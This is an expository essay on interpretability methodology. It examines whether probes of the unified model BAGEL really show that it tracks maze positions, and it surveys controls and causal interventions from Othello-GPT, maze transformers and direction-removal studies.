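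A classification probe can also be scored by distance. Arghal and colleagues took the cell that the probe rated most likely to contain the agent and counted the horizontal and vertical steps to the agent's true cell. As the grids grew, the probe found the exact cell less often, but its average error stayed below two steps even on 15×15 grids. The hidden states still encoded the agent's approximate position, which exact-cell accuracy alone would not have shown.

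For BAGEL, it matters more which cell the label refers to, because a placeholder may not stand for the current cell. In the excerpts Wu and colleagues print from the example solution, the reasoning contains 11 coordinates. Six are the start or the goal, which a model could represent by locating their markers in the picture, without following any moves. The other five are places along the route that the picture doesn't mark.

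Wu and colleagues report a single average over all placeholders. If other solutions resemble the example, a large share of that average comes from cells that require no tracking. The fine-tuned model's accuracy is near-perfect, so it must represent most of the intermediate cells as well. The pre-trained model's score could come largely from the markers. Separate accuracies for the start and goal, the current cell and the end of the next move would show whether it does, and could be computed from the hidden states that Wu and colleagues already extracted.

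Probing for different targets can also test different accounts of how a model tracks state. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studies texts in which objects move between boxes, followed by a question about one box. At the last token, one set of probes predicts where every object is, another predicts only the contents of that box, and a third predicts which objects the text has mentioned. Success with the first set would suggest that the model maintains the whole state, while success with only the second would suggest that it works out just what the question requires. The equivalent for a maze would be to probe for the goal, the cells already visited or the walls at the same token where the current cell is probed.

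A probe can also be trained to predict a future position or move. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), linear probes recover the subgoal that an agent in a grid world is heading for, although the training data contain no subgoal labels. For BAGEL, a probe for the next turn could help show whether the model updates its position after each move or has worked out the route in advance.

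Finally, a probe may do poorly because the model organises the task differently from the experimenter. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examines a transformer that solves Sudoku. Probes for the state of individual cells never became fully accurate, but probes for the state of larger units of the grid were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. Testing only individual cells would have underestimated what the model represents. Similarly, pre-trained BAGEL might represent corridors and junctions better than columns and rows, in which case a coordinate probe would detect only part of what it represents about position.

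## Ruling out other explanations for a high probe score

The near-perfect score on fine-tuned BAGEL shows that the probe can recover positions from the model's hidden states, but not that the model computed them. The probe may have computed the positions itself, the wording around the placeholders may reveal them, or the validation mazes may be too similar to the training mazes. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) finds that whether a probe accuracy of 87.8% is high or low depends on what it is compared with. Wu and colleagues made one such comparison, using a version of BAGEL with random weights.

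### Computable or already computed

By Corollary 1, the opening picture and the moves so far determine the current cell. The input therefore already contains information about the position, in Shannon's sense, so asking whether a hidden state contains it is not very useful.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, instead measure *usable information*, which depends on a chosen family *V* of probes, such as all linear ones. An encrypted document has as much Shannon information about its topic as the readable version, but less usable information. If *Y* is the property and *R* the representation, the uncertainty that remains is the lowest average loss any probe *f* in the family can reach:

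H_V(*Y* | *R*) = min over *f* in *V* of the average of −log *f*(*Y* | *R*)

The usable information is H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y* | *R*). Computation cannot add Shannon information, but it can add usable information.

In the maze, *Y* is the cell and *R* is a placeholder's hidden state after some layer. Every placeholder is the same word, so they all have the same vector before the first layer, and no probe can extract a position from it. Anything a probe finds in later layers arrived through self-attention. This may be the position, already computed, or only information from which a probe could compute it, such as a record of the moves and some of the picture's content. Accuracy could rise from layer to layer in either case. The question is how much of the computation BAGEL has done by a given layer and how much it leaves to the probe.

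### Memorised labels and selectivity

The first layer of the probe has about 14.7 million weights. Wu and colleagues do not report how many placeholders they trained the probe on, but the printed excerpts of the example solution contain 11. If they used all 8,448 training solutions with 11 placeholders each, the 80% used to train the probe would contain about 74,000 placeholders, or roughly one for every 200 weights. Each label is one of 25 cells and takes less than five bits to store, so a probe of this size could store every label in its training set.

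Memorised labels help a probe on new data only if the new data repeats something from the training data. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied a case where words recur. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the *control task*, they gave each word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "ran" might always count as an adjective. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its label. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones.

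A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. An MLP with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably raise selectivity. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the MLP did slightly better on the random labels than on the real ones. The BAGEL probe has a hidden layer of 4,096 units, so its selectivity could well be low, but nobody has measured it.

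Measuring it takes some thought, because a control task of this design would give every placeholder the same label. Belinkov makes the general point that control tasks suit properties of individual words and are hard to extend to others. Two obvious adaptations fail:

- Suppose each placeholder gets its own random cell. No probe could predict these labels on new solutions, so its score would be at chance however much it had memorised.
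- Suppose each of the 25 cells gets a random new name. A probe that can read the real cell could simply learn the new names, so selectivity would be near zero even if BAGEL tracked its position perfectly.

The random labels have to depend on something other than position that recurs across mazes. One could assign a random cell to each combination of the latest direction word and the number of placeholders so far, such as "down" and four. High accuracy on these labels would mean the probe can turn simple features of the text into arbitrary coordinates.

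*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects to control tasks because the best model for one "is a pure memorizer" (2020), which makes the task unlike the real one. This objection matters for mazes because, with new mazes in the validation set, a probe that computes positions is a bigger worry than one that memorises them.

### How much data the probe needs

Accuracy records how well a probe does in the end and ignores what it took to get there. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both together. They imagine that Alice has the hidden states and the labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In the simpler of their two methods, she sends the first *t*₁ labels without any compression. Both of them train the same probe on these, and she uses its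 predictions to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. With *K* possible labels, the total length is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels in block *i* + 1)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first *i* blocks.

Suppose there are 10,000 placeholders and 25 cells, with blocks ending at 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The first 100 labels take 464 bits to encode. If the position is easy to read, the next 900 might take one bit each and the last 9,000 a tenth of a bit each, for a total of about 2,300 bits. If the probe has to learn a complicated rule, those labels might take four bits and two bits each instead, for a total of about 22,000. A probe trained on all 10,000 placeholders might still reach the same final accuracy in both cases.

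At ELMo's lowest layer, Voita and Titov found that their MLP probe was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). But the description length was 302 kilobits for the random labels and 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs at this layer, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight, while description length was shorter for the real ones in all ten.

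For BAGEL, this would only require training the existing probe on growing shares of the data. A probe that learns to follow routes through walls would presumably need many examples, so short descriptions for the fine-tuned model would be hard to explain that way. But the method has no threshold for "short", so one would have to compare description lengths across layers or across the three versions of BAGEL.

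### A probe that adds up the moves

If the hidden state at a placeholder contained only the moves and their lengths, a probe with enough capacity could add them up and output the correct cell, even though BAGEL had never represented that cell.

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, designed a control for a very similar problem. They trained a language model to write programs for a robot on an 8×8 grid, using five operations such as "move" and "turnRight". The model received the grid before and after each program, but never the states in between. They then trained probes to predict the robot's state after each operation: its direction, its offset from the start, and whether it faced an obstacle.

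They tested whether the probes were interpreting the program themselves by keeping the hidden states and changing the meaning of the operations. One version swapped left and right turns, and another gave every operation the meaning of a different one. For example, "turnRight" moved the robot forward. They recomputed the robot's path under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict it from the same hidden states. If the hidden states held only a list of operations, probes should be able to apply the new meanings as easily as the original ones. The scores below are geometric means of the accuracies for the three properties, in percent.

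| Probe | True meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| 1-layer MLP | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| 2-layer MLP | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe scored highest with the true meanings, so Jin and Rinard reject the idea that the hidden states hold only a list. But the largest probe also reached 76.1% on a path the model had no reason to represent. So a high score from a powerful probe is weak evidence unless we know how well the same probe does with the wrong meanings.

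Exchanging "right" and "down" while leaving "left" and "up" alone is a better control than swapping left and right. In a maze, a left-right swap gives a mirror image of the true position, which a probe could calculate from the true cell and the start. If the moves keep their lengths and ignore walls, exchanging "right" and "down" turns the example route into (2, 1), (2, 2), (4, 2), (3, 2), (4, 2), (3, 2), (4, 2). The route now ends at (4, 2) instead of (1, 5), and a probe can't derive the new endpoint from the true one without knowing the moves. Some other routes would leave the grid and would have to be excluded. A probe that did equally well on both routes would probably be adding up the moves. The test is less informative if BAGEL represents both its position and its past moves, since a large probe could then succeed on both routes.

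### Clues in the wording

Masking removes the coordinates but leaves the descriptions around them. In the text of the example solution, the maze boundary is above both (2, 1) and (3, 1), which places them in row 1, and to the left of (1, 4), which places it in column 1. The goal is in the "lower-left corner", which gives both its column and its row. The seven waypoints have 14 coordinate values, and the wording of the printed excerpts fixes five of them. If "directly above" the goal means the adjacent cell, the wording fixes seven, because (1, 4) must then be in row 4, and so must (2, 4), from which the solver moves left. This count comes from reading a single example, and Wu and colleagues did not make one.

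The clues matter more for the probe's score than five out of 14 suggests, because the score averages over placeholders and four of the 11 placeholders in the excerpts stand for the goal. The wording determines 14 of the 22 coordinate values in those placeholders. A reader who guessed the other eight at random would get about 71% of the values right on average.

BAGEL cannot use all of these clues, because a text token draws only on earlier tokens and several clues come after the placeholder they describe. For example, the first mention of the goal gives its masked position and then its corner. The clues that come before their placeholders determine eight of the 22 values, and guessing the rest would bring the average accuracy to about 49%, still far above the 20% that one would take as chance. Wording could therefore account for a good part of the pre-trained model's score, depending on how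 high that score is. It cannot account for near-perfect accuracy if most solutions resemble this one, because one cannot tell from the text alone where the downward corridor ends.

The direct control is to train a probe on the hidden states of a second model that reads the masked text up to each placeholder without seeing the picture. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used this approach with a 70-billion-parameter language model. A probe for prompts that derailed the model's responses reached a balanced accuracy of 0.866. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a one-billion-parameter model that had only read the prompts, so much of the signal came from the prompts themselves. The remaining gap may partly reflect closer reading by the larger model, so a text-only control for BAGEL should use a capable model. *Excess Separability* (2026) goes further and calls for the strongest classifier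 one can build from surface differences, in addition to a test with random labels.

Subtracting the reader's score from the probe's can mislead. Suppose the wording gives the position at half of the placeholders and BAGEL represents it only at the other half. The reader and the probe would each score 60%, counting lucky guesses, so the difference would be zero, even though BAGEL represents exactly the positions that the wording doesn't give. Hewitt and colleagues avoid this with *conditional probing*. They train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the hidden states together, then subtract the first score from the second. In this example, the combined probe could reach 100%, so the method would attribute 40 points to the hidden states.

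One can also hold the wording constant. *SpatialProbe* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models update their hidden states when a question describes an object being moved or rotated. Because a probe might pick up the new answer from the description alone, they changed the description so that a different object moved and the correct answer stayed the same. They measured how often the probe still predicted a change, and counted only success above that rate.

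The equivalent for mazes is a pair of pictures whose masked solutions are identical word for word. In one, the corridor down from (3, 1) ends at (3, 3), and in the other it ends one cell earlier. A probe that relies only on the text must give the same answer for both mazes, so it will get one wrong. This is the hardest control for wording to dispute, and it doesn't require a second model.

### Seeing the markers without following the route

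Six of the 11 placeholders in the excerpts stand for the start or the goal, which the picture marks. A probe that got all six right and guessed the other five would average 64%, well below the fine-tuned model's score. For the pre-trained model, separate scores for the start, the goal and the intermediate cells would show whether the probe can identify more than the marked cells.

High probe scores on the intermediate cells are harder to interpret because the picture determines the whole solution. A model might find the route from the picture and then match each placeholder to the next corner on it, largely ignoring the moves in the text. One can test for this by writing text that leaves the route. In the example maze, the way down from the start leads into a dead end. If the solver goes down there, the next placeholder stands for a cell that is not on the solution. A probe that still gives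 the right cell would show that BAGEL's hidden states reflect the moves in the text.

### Uneven labels and similar mazes

If some columns are more common than others among the placeholders, a probe can beat 20% by always choosing the most common one. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a probe's accuracy depends on choices such as how one handles these imbalances and how one splits the data. In an extreme case, Jin and Rinard found that about a fifth of the way through training, their model wrote the same program for every question, nine "pickMarker" operations in a row. Probe scores looked high because there was hardly anything to predict. At this stage, the true meanings no longer had an advantage over the swapped ones, as should be the case.

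A maze study should report the accuracy of always choosing the most common column and row, ideally separately for the start, the goal and the intermediate cells. A permutation test can then show whether a modest score is better than chance. *From Behavior to Mechanism* retrained its probe on 200 random shufflings of the labels, and from layer 16 onward the probe trained on the real labels scored higher than all 200. For the maze data, the test should swap complete sets of labels between solutions, because the placeholders within a solution are not independent. The test rules out only chance, since a probe that relied on the wording would also pass it easily.

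Similar mazes in the training and validation sets, however, could let the probe benefit from memorising. Exact duplicates should be rare. If there is exactly one route between any two cells, as in most generated mazes, a 5×5 maze has about 558 million possible layouts, so 8,448 layouts drawn with equal probability should contain about 0.06 identical pairs on average. But many layouts share the same start, goal and route and differ only in corridors that the solver never enters. Wu and colleagues split their data by solution, which doesn't prevent this.

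A stricter split would put all solutions with the same route in either the training data or the test data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) does something similar for text, using each sentence template in only one of the two sets. The maze solutions also began as templates, so one could hold out phrasings as well as routes. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), a probe for moral judgements scored 0.85 on sentence constructions missing from its training data, compared with 0.63 for a classifier that used only individual words.

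The BAGEL probe predicts columns and rows separately, which allows an even harder test. One can remove every placeholder for (3, 3) from its training data and check whether it predicts that cell correctly. To do so, it would have to combine what it learned about column 3 from other rows with what it learned about row 3 from other columns, so a probe that had memorised individual cells or routes would fail.

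### What the random-weights baseline shows

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper warns that probing and other methods can likewise produce plausible findings about networks that have learned nothing, and recommends testing each finding against explicit alternatives. The simplest alternative is a version of the model with random weights.

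BAGEL passes this test clearly, since the probes were at chance on the random version. Uneven labels can't explain the high scores, because the probes had the same labels in every version and a probe can learn the most common one from any hidden states. Leakage between similar mazes also becomes a less likely explanation, though a random network may scramble its input so badly that the probe can't recognise a familiar maze. A lack of training data probably doesn't explain the failure on the random version, assuming that all versions used the same solutions, because the same kind of probe succeeded on the other two.

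The result is more striking because random networks do well on some other probing tasks. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the lowest layer with random ones, and probes for parts of speech still reached 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the trained model. Description length showed a much clearer gap, at 294 kilobits for the random model and 192 for the trained one. But most words have a usual part of speech, so a probe can often predict it by identifying the word. At a maze placeholder the word is always "masked", which makes the task harder for a random network.

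For the same reason, beating the baseline shows only that a trained model brings some useful information to the placeholder. That information could be a list of moves, the clue that the boundary is overhead, or the location of the blue X. Any of these could raise a probe's score above chance without the model doing any tracking.

Wu and colleagues also do not say whether they randomised the image encoder along with the language model. If they did, the random version could barely have used the picture. A fairer comparison would keep BAGEL's trained encoder and word vectors and randomise only the 28 layers above them, much as Voita and Titov did with ELMo. Hewitt and Liang used a similar baseline, an untrained network on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. An MLP probe reached 97.1% accuracy on this baseline and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer, which alone would suggest that the second layer added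 nothing. But the probe's selectivity was 1.6 points on the baseline and 8.8 on ELMo's second layer.

The table lists the controls for BAGEL and the result expected under each explanation. Comparing BAGEL with a vision-language model trained on the same solutions would test the effect of image generation, not the validity of the probe.

| Rival explanation | Control | Result if the rival is right | Result if BAGEL tracks its position | Run on BAGEL? |
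|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probe memorises labels | Random cells tied to the latest direction and the placeholder's number | Accuracy close to that on real cells | Clearly lower accuracy | No |
| The probe learns a complicated rule | Description length | Long, and accuracy rises slowly with more data | Short, and accuracy rises quickly | No |
| The probe adds up the moves | "Right" and "down" exchanged | Same accuracy on true and altered routes | Higher accuracy on true routes, especially with small probes | No |
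| The wording gives positions away | A reader with only the earlier text | Reader matches the probe | Reader does much worse | No |
| The wording gives positions away | Two mazes with identical text | Same answer for both | Right answer for each | No |
| The probe finds only the markers | Separate scores for start, goal and other cells | Near chance on other cells | High on all cells | No, but the fine-tuned model's average is too high for this |
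| BAGEL sees the route and ignores the moves | Text that enters a dead end | Errors once the text leaves the route | Accurate in the dead end too | No |
| Some cells are more common | Always choosing the most common column and row | Matches the probe | Far below the probe | Indirectly, through random weights |
| Training and validation mazes are alike | Splits by route, or one cell left out of training | Accuracy drops sharply | Accuracy holds up | Only a split by solution |
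| Any network would give this score | Random weights | Well above chance | At or near chance | Yes, at chance |

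## Testing whether the model uses the positions it encodes

The BAGEL probe could pass all of these controls and still read positions that have no effect on the route. Suppose BAGEL works out the whole solution from the picture before it writes the first move, and keeps the list of turns in the hidden states of the question. The hidden state at a placeholder might also contain the current cell, as a by-product of attention to the picture, but the next direction would come from the list. A probe would then read the cell perfectly, even though erasing the cell from the hidden state would not change the route.

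*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* reports a possible case of unused information in Emu3, another unified model. The researchers used "navigate", a set of 250 questions that describe a series of steps and turns and ask whether the walker ends up back at the start. A linear probe on the hidden state of each question's last token predicted whether the walker finished ahead of or behind the start with 90.4% accuracy, against 67% for always choosing the more common answer. Emu3 answered only 12–18% of the questions correctly. The researchers conclude that Emu3 encodes this information but doesn't use it. However, the probe did best at the first layer, where the model has done little computation, so the probe may only have learned which words tend to go with each answer.

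A *causal intervention* changes a hidden state while the model is running, to see how its behaviour changes. Removing information tests whether the model needs it. Replacing it with different information is a stricter test, because researchers can predict what the model should do next, not only that it should do worse. If they change the encoded cell from (3, 3) to (2, 3) and the model then moves as though it were at (2, 3), it must be using the encoded cell. If its moves only get worse, the change may have damaged something else.

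Wu and colleagues did not test whether BAGEL uses the positions it encodes. The clearest evidence that a transformer can use a state it was never shown comes from much smaller models.

### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Many discs change colour several times in a game, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show which moves are legal.

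*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), the study behind Wu and colleagues' probing approach, trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and hidden states of 512 numbers. Its input is only a list of squares, such as A4 and H6, without the rules, the board or the colour of each disc. After training, its most likely next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

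They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. An MLP probe had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% on a version of the model with random weights. A linear probe's error rate never got below 20%.

To test whether the model used this information, they chose one square and edited the hidden state until the MLP probe read a different board. Ordinary training changes a probe's weights to fit the hidden states. Here the weights stay fixed and the hidden state *x* changes instead:

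*x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*

*L* is the probe's loss with the edited board as the correct answer, and α is the step size. Li and colleagues edited the hidden state of the latest move and repeated the edit after each later layer. A single edit would probably have failed, because later layers use the unedited hidden states of earlier moves and partly restore the original board.

If the model uses the encoded board, editing that board should change its predictions to the moves that are legal on the edited board. The test compares the *N* legal moves on the edited board with the model's *N* most likely moves, and counts as errors both the illegal moves the model included and the legal moves it missed. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports results for 1,000 positions. Scored against the edited board, the model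 averaged 2.72 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits worked even when no legal game could have led to the new board. Random damage would not produce the right moves for a new board, so this is strong evidence that the encoded board helps determine the model's predictions.

### Mine and yours

Nanda and colleagues also explained why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players and encodes whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", but never did better than about 75% with the colours as labels.

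Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black when *m* × *t* is 1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe can add multiples of *m* and *t* but cannot multiply them, so it cannot recover the colour even if the hidden state represents both numbers perfectly.

This made editing the board much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the hidden state at every layer, instead of adjusting it step by step. When they flipped a disc this way, the model made 0.10 errors on average. When they erased one, it made 0.02, compared with 0.11 for edits through the nonlinear probe. Plain addition works just as well, which matters because an edit through an MLP could in principle exploit a quirk of the MLP.

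BAGEL might likewise represent a cell relative to the direction of travel instead of by column and row. An intervention along the wrong direction in activation space would then fail, even if the model used the position it encodes at every step.

### Rules or heuristics

Othello-GPT uses the encoded board but may not always depend on it. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which their probe could read all 64 squares with the first layer at which the model's top *N* moves were all legal. From about move 30, halfway through the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end.

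They suggest that simpler cues may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. A model could do well by checking whether an empty square has certain discs around it. Even so, editing the board changed the predicted moves in 1,000 late positions, with an average of only 0.112 errors. The model may therefore have several ways of finding a legal move, some of which use less of the board than others.

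This leaves open what Othello-GPT has learned. It might apply the general rule for trapping discs, or it might use many local patterns, such as "A4 is legal if it is empty, B4 is the opponent's and C4 is mine". Both would take the board as input, so editing the board would change the moves in either case. Only positions where the rule and the patterns give different moves could distinguish them. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) re-examined the claim that such models represent the board, using new probing methods on several language models.

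A maze allows similar shortcuts. In a corridor, a solver that never turns back has only one way to go, and it can choose that way from the nearby walls without knowing its row and column. Editing the encoded position would be most informative where the edited position and the shortcut lead to different moves.

### Adding and removing connections in a maze

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) reports interventions on transformers that solve mazes described in text. The mazes come from the same library that Wu and colleagues used. Each input lists the pairs of neighbouring cells with no wall between them, in random order and separated by semicolons, followed by the start and the goal. The model must output the cells along the route.

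The two models studied, named Stan and Terry, each have six layers and about 19 million parameters. To represent token order, Stan learned a separate vector for each position in the input, while Terry uses rotary embeddings, which build the distance between tokens into the attention calculation. Stan solved 96.6% of mazes and Terry 94.3%.

Some attention heads gather information about each connection at the semicolon that follows it. In the first layer, three of Stan's eight heads and all four of Terry's attend from a semicolon to one or both of the cells just before it. In Stan, one of these heads attends more to cells whose coordinates add up to an even number, and another attends more to cells with an odd sum. Two neighbouring cells always have one even sum and one odd sum, so together these two heads can pick up both ends of a connection.

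To find out how the models represent the connections, Spies and colleagues trained *sparse autoencoders* on the hidden states after the first layer. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state *h* as a combination of a few features from a large set. In its standard form, it computes

*f* = ReLU(*W* *h* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *D* *f* + *c*

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes *ĥ* as close to *h* as possible while penalising large values in *f*, so most features are zero for any given hidden state. The method doesn't require the experimenter to decide in advance what the features should represent. Spies and colleagues used four times as many features as there are numbers in a hidden state. On average, about 21 were active at once in Terry and 28 in Stan. Replacing the hidden states with their reconstructions made practically no difference to the models' output.

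They then trained decision trees to predict, from the features at a semicolon, whether that semicolon followed a particular connection. In Terry, a single feature was enough for each connection. Stan used two, one specific to the connection and one active at semicolons in general. As a check, they replaced the output of individual attention heads with its average over mazes without the connection. The features changed as the heads' attention patterns suggested they would, so the two methods agree on where the representation comes from.

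Spies and colleagues intervened by switching features on and off, with 200 examples for each connection. To add a connection, they set its feature to a high value at every semicolon, which can open a shortcut that isn't in the input. In one example, they switched on Terry's feature 250, which represents the connection between (1, 2) and (1, 3), and Terry's route then went through the missing wall. To test removal, they gave the model a maze with an extra connection and set that connection's feature to zero, so the model should have acted as if the wall were still there.

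Adding connections generally worked better than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the models may depend more on the presence of a connection than on its absence. Alternatively, the removal may be incomplete. The two cells are still in the input, so later layers could retrieve the connection from their tokens even after the feature at the semicolon is gone.

Stan's results show that an intervention can fail for reasons unrelated to how the model represents walls. Switching on a connection worked in 35% of cases, while every attempt to remove one failed. But the removal test required an input with one more connection than Stan had seen in training, and Stan could not solve such mazes at all. The removals therefore failed because the input was too long. Stan could sometimes use an extra connection added through a feature, even though it could not handle the same connection in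 the text.

An earlier attempt to intervene on maze transformers with linear probes failed. Spies and colleagues attribute this to Stan's two-part code, since intervening along a single probe direction would also disturb the general semicolon feature. If they are right, an intervention can fail even when the model uses the information, because the direction mixes that information with something else.

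These experiments show that a transformer can use an internal map to choose its route, but they don't show that it can use a position that isn't written in the text. Stan and Terry write every cell of the route, so the text always includes their current position, whereas BAGEL's position is not written in the implicit format.

### Removing a direction from BAGEL

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking* intervenes on BAGEL itself, though with text-only questions and no maze coordinates. The researchers wanted to know whether training on images changes how a model reasons about space when it has no image to look at. For each of ten model configurations, they looked for a direction in the hidden states that separates text from images. If μ_text and μ_visual are the average hidden states of text tokens and image tokens, the direction is

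*v* = (μ_text − μ_visual) / ‖μ_text − μ_visual‖

They then reduced each hidden state's component along this direction:

*h* ← *h* − α(*h*·*v*)*v*

For example, if *h* = (3, 4) and *v* = (1, 0), then *h*·*v* = 3. Setting α to 1 removes the whole component along *v* and gives (0, 4), while setting it to 0.5 removes half and gives (1.5, 4).

BAGEL has two kinds of image tokens, so the researchers computed one direction using the generation path's image tokens and another using the understanding path's. Removing the generation-path direction changes the hidden states of text, which the understanding expert computes, but does not switch off image generation.

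An intervention's selective loss is the change in accuracy on control tasks, such as evaluating Boolean expressions, minus the change on spatial tasks, so a positive value means that accuracy fell more on spatial tasks. With α set to 0.5 in BAGEL's last seven layers, the generation-path direction gave a selective loss of 16.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.7 to 23.0). None of 22 random directions had as large an effect. The understanding-path direction gave −10.9 points, which was not significantly different from zero.

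The figure of 16.8 points is not the total loss on spatial tasks, and the intervention also reduced accuracy on the control tasks. In a further experiment with the same strength of intervention, average accuracy on the control tasks fell from 77.6% to 44.0%, and accuracy on navigate fell from 58.0% to 3.6%. Navigate has only two possible answers, so a model that had lost track of the walker but still answered would get about half right. The 3.6% score suggests that BAGEL mostly stopped giving usable answers. The researchers checked how often Qwen3-VL and Chameleon completed their answers, but did not check this for BAGEL.

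The damage also extended well beyond spatial reasoning. Accuracy fell by 53.6 points on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and by 25.2 points on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. Among the additional benchmarks the researchers group as spatial, the largest loss was 43.2 points, on questions about why characters do things. On the path-finding task, which is the closest to a maze, the loss was 12.4 points, compared with 0.4 for the understanding-path direction. The researchers call BAGEL's results on these outside benchmarks "a non-selective dosage boundary" and do not count them as evidence that the effect carries over.

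The size of the change may explain much of this damage. In layers 21 to 26, counting from zero, the generation-path direction accounts for 47–58% of the squared length of BAGEL's hidden states, mainly because it overlaps with their average. A random direction among 3,584 dimensions accounts for about 0.03%. Removing half of the component shifts a typical hidden state by roughly 35% of its length, while doing the same along a random direction shifts it by less than 1%. This makes the comparison with 22 random directions much weaker than it sounds. The researchers ran a fairer control on Chameleon-7B, removing equal amounts along the real and random directions. The real direction gave a selective loss of 15.2 points, and the random ones averaged −1.9.

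### A probe at 0.73 with no selective effect

For the understanding path, the researchers found that a probe along the direction reached an accuracy of 0.73 in BAGEL's last layer, but removing the direction had no selective effect. They present this as an example of information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use in that form. The probe's task was to tell navigate questions from Boolean expressions, which limits the example's relevance to mazes. The two sets use very different words, and a probe given the whole hidden state could separate them almost perfectly at every layer.

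Other probes in the study predicted something closer to a maze position. The researchers trained linear probes on the whole hidden state in BAGEL's last layer, using only navigate questions. One probe predicted whether the walker finished ahead of or behind the start with 82.5% accuracy, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common answer. Another predicted whether the final distance from the start was above the median with 78.4% accuracy, compared with a 50% baseline.

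But the directions the researchers removed predict these properties poorly. In their account, such a direction carries something the model needs for spatial tasks but doesn't record the walker's location. Removing it therefore doesn't remove a position, and even if performance dropped only on spatial tasks, that would not show that BAGEL uses the positions a probe can read.

They also tried removing larger subspaces. If the columns of *B* are *k* perpendicular directions, the formula becomes *h* ← *h* − α*BB*ᵀ*h*. Removing 16 directions from the understanding path lowered accuracy by 32.3 points on control tasks and 19.7 points on spatial tasks. They also removed the generation-path direction while amplifying these 16 directions to see if they could compensate. Spatial accuracy recovered by 6.9 points and control accuracy by 5.1, so the recovery wasn't specific to spatial tasks either. The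 researchers infer that spatial information in the understanding path is entangled with information the model needs for many other purposes.

### Did image training create the effect?

The researchers also applied directions from multimodal models to text-only models, such as from Chameleon-7B to LLaMA-7B. The same direction lowered accuracy on navigate by 27.2 points in Chameleon but only 2.0 in LLaMA, so they conclude that multimodal training introduced the effect.

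The Qwen models gave a different result. A direction from the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL caused a selective loss of 18.5 points in the text-only Qwen2.5-7B. A direction from Qwen3-VL-8B caused a selective loss of about 34 points in Qwen3-8B, along with a loss of about 5 points on every task. In Qwen3-VL-8B itself, the direction caused a selective loss of 30 points and did not affect the control tasks. Multimodal training seems to have strengthened or isolated something already present in these language models.

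BAGEL is also built on Qwen2.5. When the researchers applied its generation-path direction to the text-only Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on navigate fell by 5.3 points, but accuracy on the control tasks fell about as much, so the effect was not selective. A direction from another model does have a selective effect in Qwen2.5-7B. This comparison cannot show that learning to generate images made the difference, because BAGEL's further training also included text, reading images and video. The researchers say that controlled training experiments would be needed.

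The contrast between the two paths is also not as clear in other unified models. In Janus-Pro, the generation-path direction gave a selective loss of 8.0 points. But in a separate run on 27 tasks, the score on the navigate task fell by 28.7 points with the generation-path direction and by 24.0 points with the understanding-path direction.

The researchers state that their interventions test whether a model depends on a direction, but do not identify the parts of the network that produce or use the signal, or show that the model forms anything like a picture. They add that single directions and linear subspaces can miss information that a model encodes nonlinearly or spreads widely.

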